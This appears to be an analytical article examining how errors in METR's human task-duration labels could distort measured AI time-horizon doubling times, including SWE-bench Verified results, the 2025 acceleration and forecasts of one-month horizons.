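All six models did much better on these issues than expected from the contractors' times. They may have seen the public repairs in training. The agent software also differed, because Kwa and colleagues took the results from SWE-bench's public records instead of running their own agents. If such advantages multiplied every model's horizon by about the same factor, they would not affect the growth rate, and stretched labels could still explain the 70-day doubling time.

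But the advantages may have grown during 2024, as developers built better software for this benchmark and models saw more of its solutions. That would shorten the measured doubling time even if every label were right. GPT-4o's results suggest that something like this happened. Its horizon is almost the same as the older GPT-4's on METR's tasks, but five times as long as GPT-4's on SWE-bench Verified. Wrong labels can't easily explain that gap, since both models faced the same issues with the same labels.

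The value of b is also calculated from just six issues, which barely constrain it. If the typical issue in the lowest bin takes 6 minutes, which the four baselines there don't rule out, b is 1.1 and the predicted doubling time is 129 days. If it takes an hour, b is 4.4 and the predicted doubling time is 33 days. Some of the stretching comes from METR's choice of one minute as the floor of that bin. With a floor of five minutes, b would be 1.9. Stretched labels are therefore a plausible reason for the fast trend on SWE-bench Verified, but we can't say how much of it they explain.

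### The long labels and the acceleration of 2025

A similar problem, this time with long tasks, could affect METR's own trend. In his post, Kwa argues that even errors that vary with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. But he adds, crediting his METR colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated durations could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

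Both can be right, because they cover different stretches of the trend. In METR's table of January 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6, released 346 days later, has a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. If the labels on long tasks are twice the true durations, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 6 hours, and the doubling time rises to 134 days.

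The same error matters much less over the whole period since 2019. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds. Growth from 2 seconds to 12 hours in seven years is 14.4 doublings, or one every 177 days. Halving the last horizon removes one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 190 days. That is a 7 percent increase, compared with 39 percent when the trend is calculated over only the last year.

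The next table shows how other corrections to the horizon of Opus 4.6 would change the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Assumption about the task durations | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as listed | 12 hours | 97 days |
| Nothing longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours | about 102 days |
| Noise removed with SIMEX | 7.6 hours | 118 days |
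| Long labels twice too long | 6 hours | 134 days |
| Long labels half as long as they should be | 24 hours | about 75 days |

The 60-minute horizon was published before METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the 12-hour horizon was published after it. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and generally changed earlier ones less. If it changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 10 percent in either direction, the doubling time of 97 days would become 93 or 100, so mixing the two horizons matters less than a bias in the labels for long tasks.

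For the acceleration to disappear, the labels around 12 hours would have to be too long by a factor of 3.5. Opus 4.6 would then have a horizon of about 3.4 hours, which matches a doubling time of 196 days, METR's figure for the period since 2019. METR's single estimates are often off by a factor of 3.5, but an average error that large across more than twenty tasks would be surprising. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

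Errors in the long labels would affect a forecast twice. If one simply extends the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Opus 4.6, models reach a one-month horizon in February 2027. If the long labels are twice too long, the models start from 6 hours instead of 12 and also improve more slowly, and the date moves to November 2027. About a third of that nine-month delay comes from the lower starting point and the rest from the slower growth. (A line through two models is too fragile to use as a real forecast.)

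METR's change of task suite in January 2026 altered the trend by a similar amount. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Wrong estimates may also have contributed, since the number of long tasks without a baseline rose from 8 to 26.

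Equal multiples of human time might not be equal increases in difficulty for AI models, even if every duration were right. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This helps explain the fast growth while models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, but not the rise from one hour to twelve.

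### Are the long labels too long or too short?

There are arguments for bias in both directions. If leaving out failed attempts shortens the long durations most, b is below 1 and models may be improving faster than the trend shows.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, also argues that the durations are too short for this reason. It proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners were. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

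That measure uses the same durations, so it doesn't remove their bias, as the post acknowledges. It also counts baseliners giving up early as evidence that people can't do a task, which makes it easier for a model to overtake them.

ErnestScribbler also suspects a second bias, that harder tasks had stronger baseliners, which would put b below 1 as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. The finding that the doubling time hardly moves does not cover this case.

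The arguments that the long task durations are overestimated mainly concern tasks without baselines. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and in at least one case METR paid more when the reported time was higher. The contributor points out that these errors could combine with durations that are too short for the timed tasks, which tend to be easier. Progress would then look faster than it is as models move from the timed tasks to the estimated ones.

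The best models went from tasks of around one hour to tasks of around 12 hours between early 2025 and early 2026. Even small biases in the estimated durations could change the trend over that period. If the estimates are too short by a factor of 1.3 around one hour and too long by a factor of 1.5 around 12 hours, the true doubling time over that year is about 132 days instead of 97.
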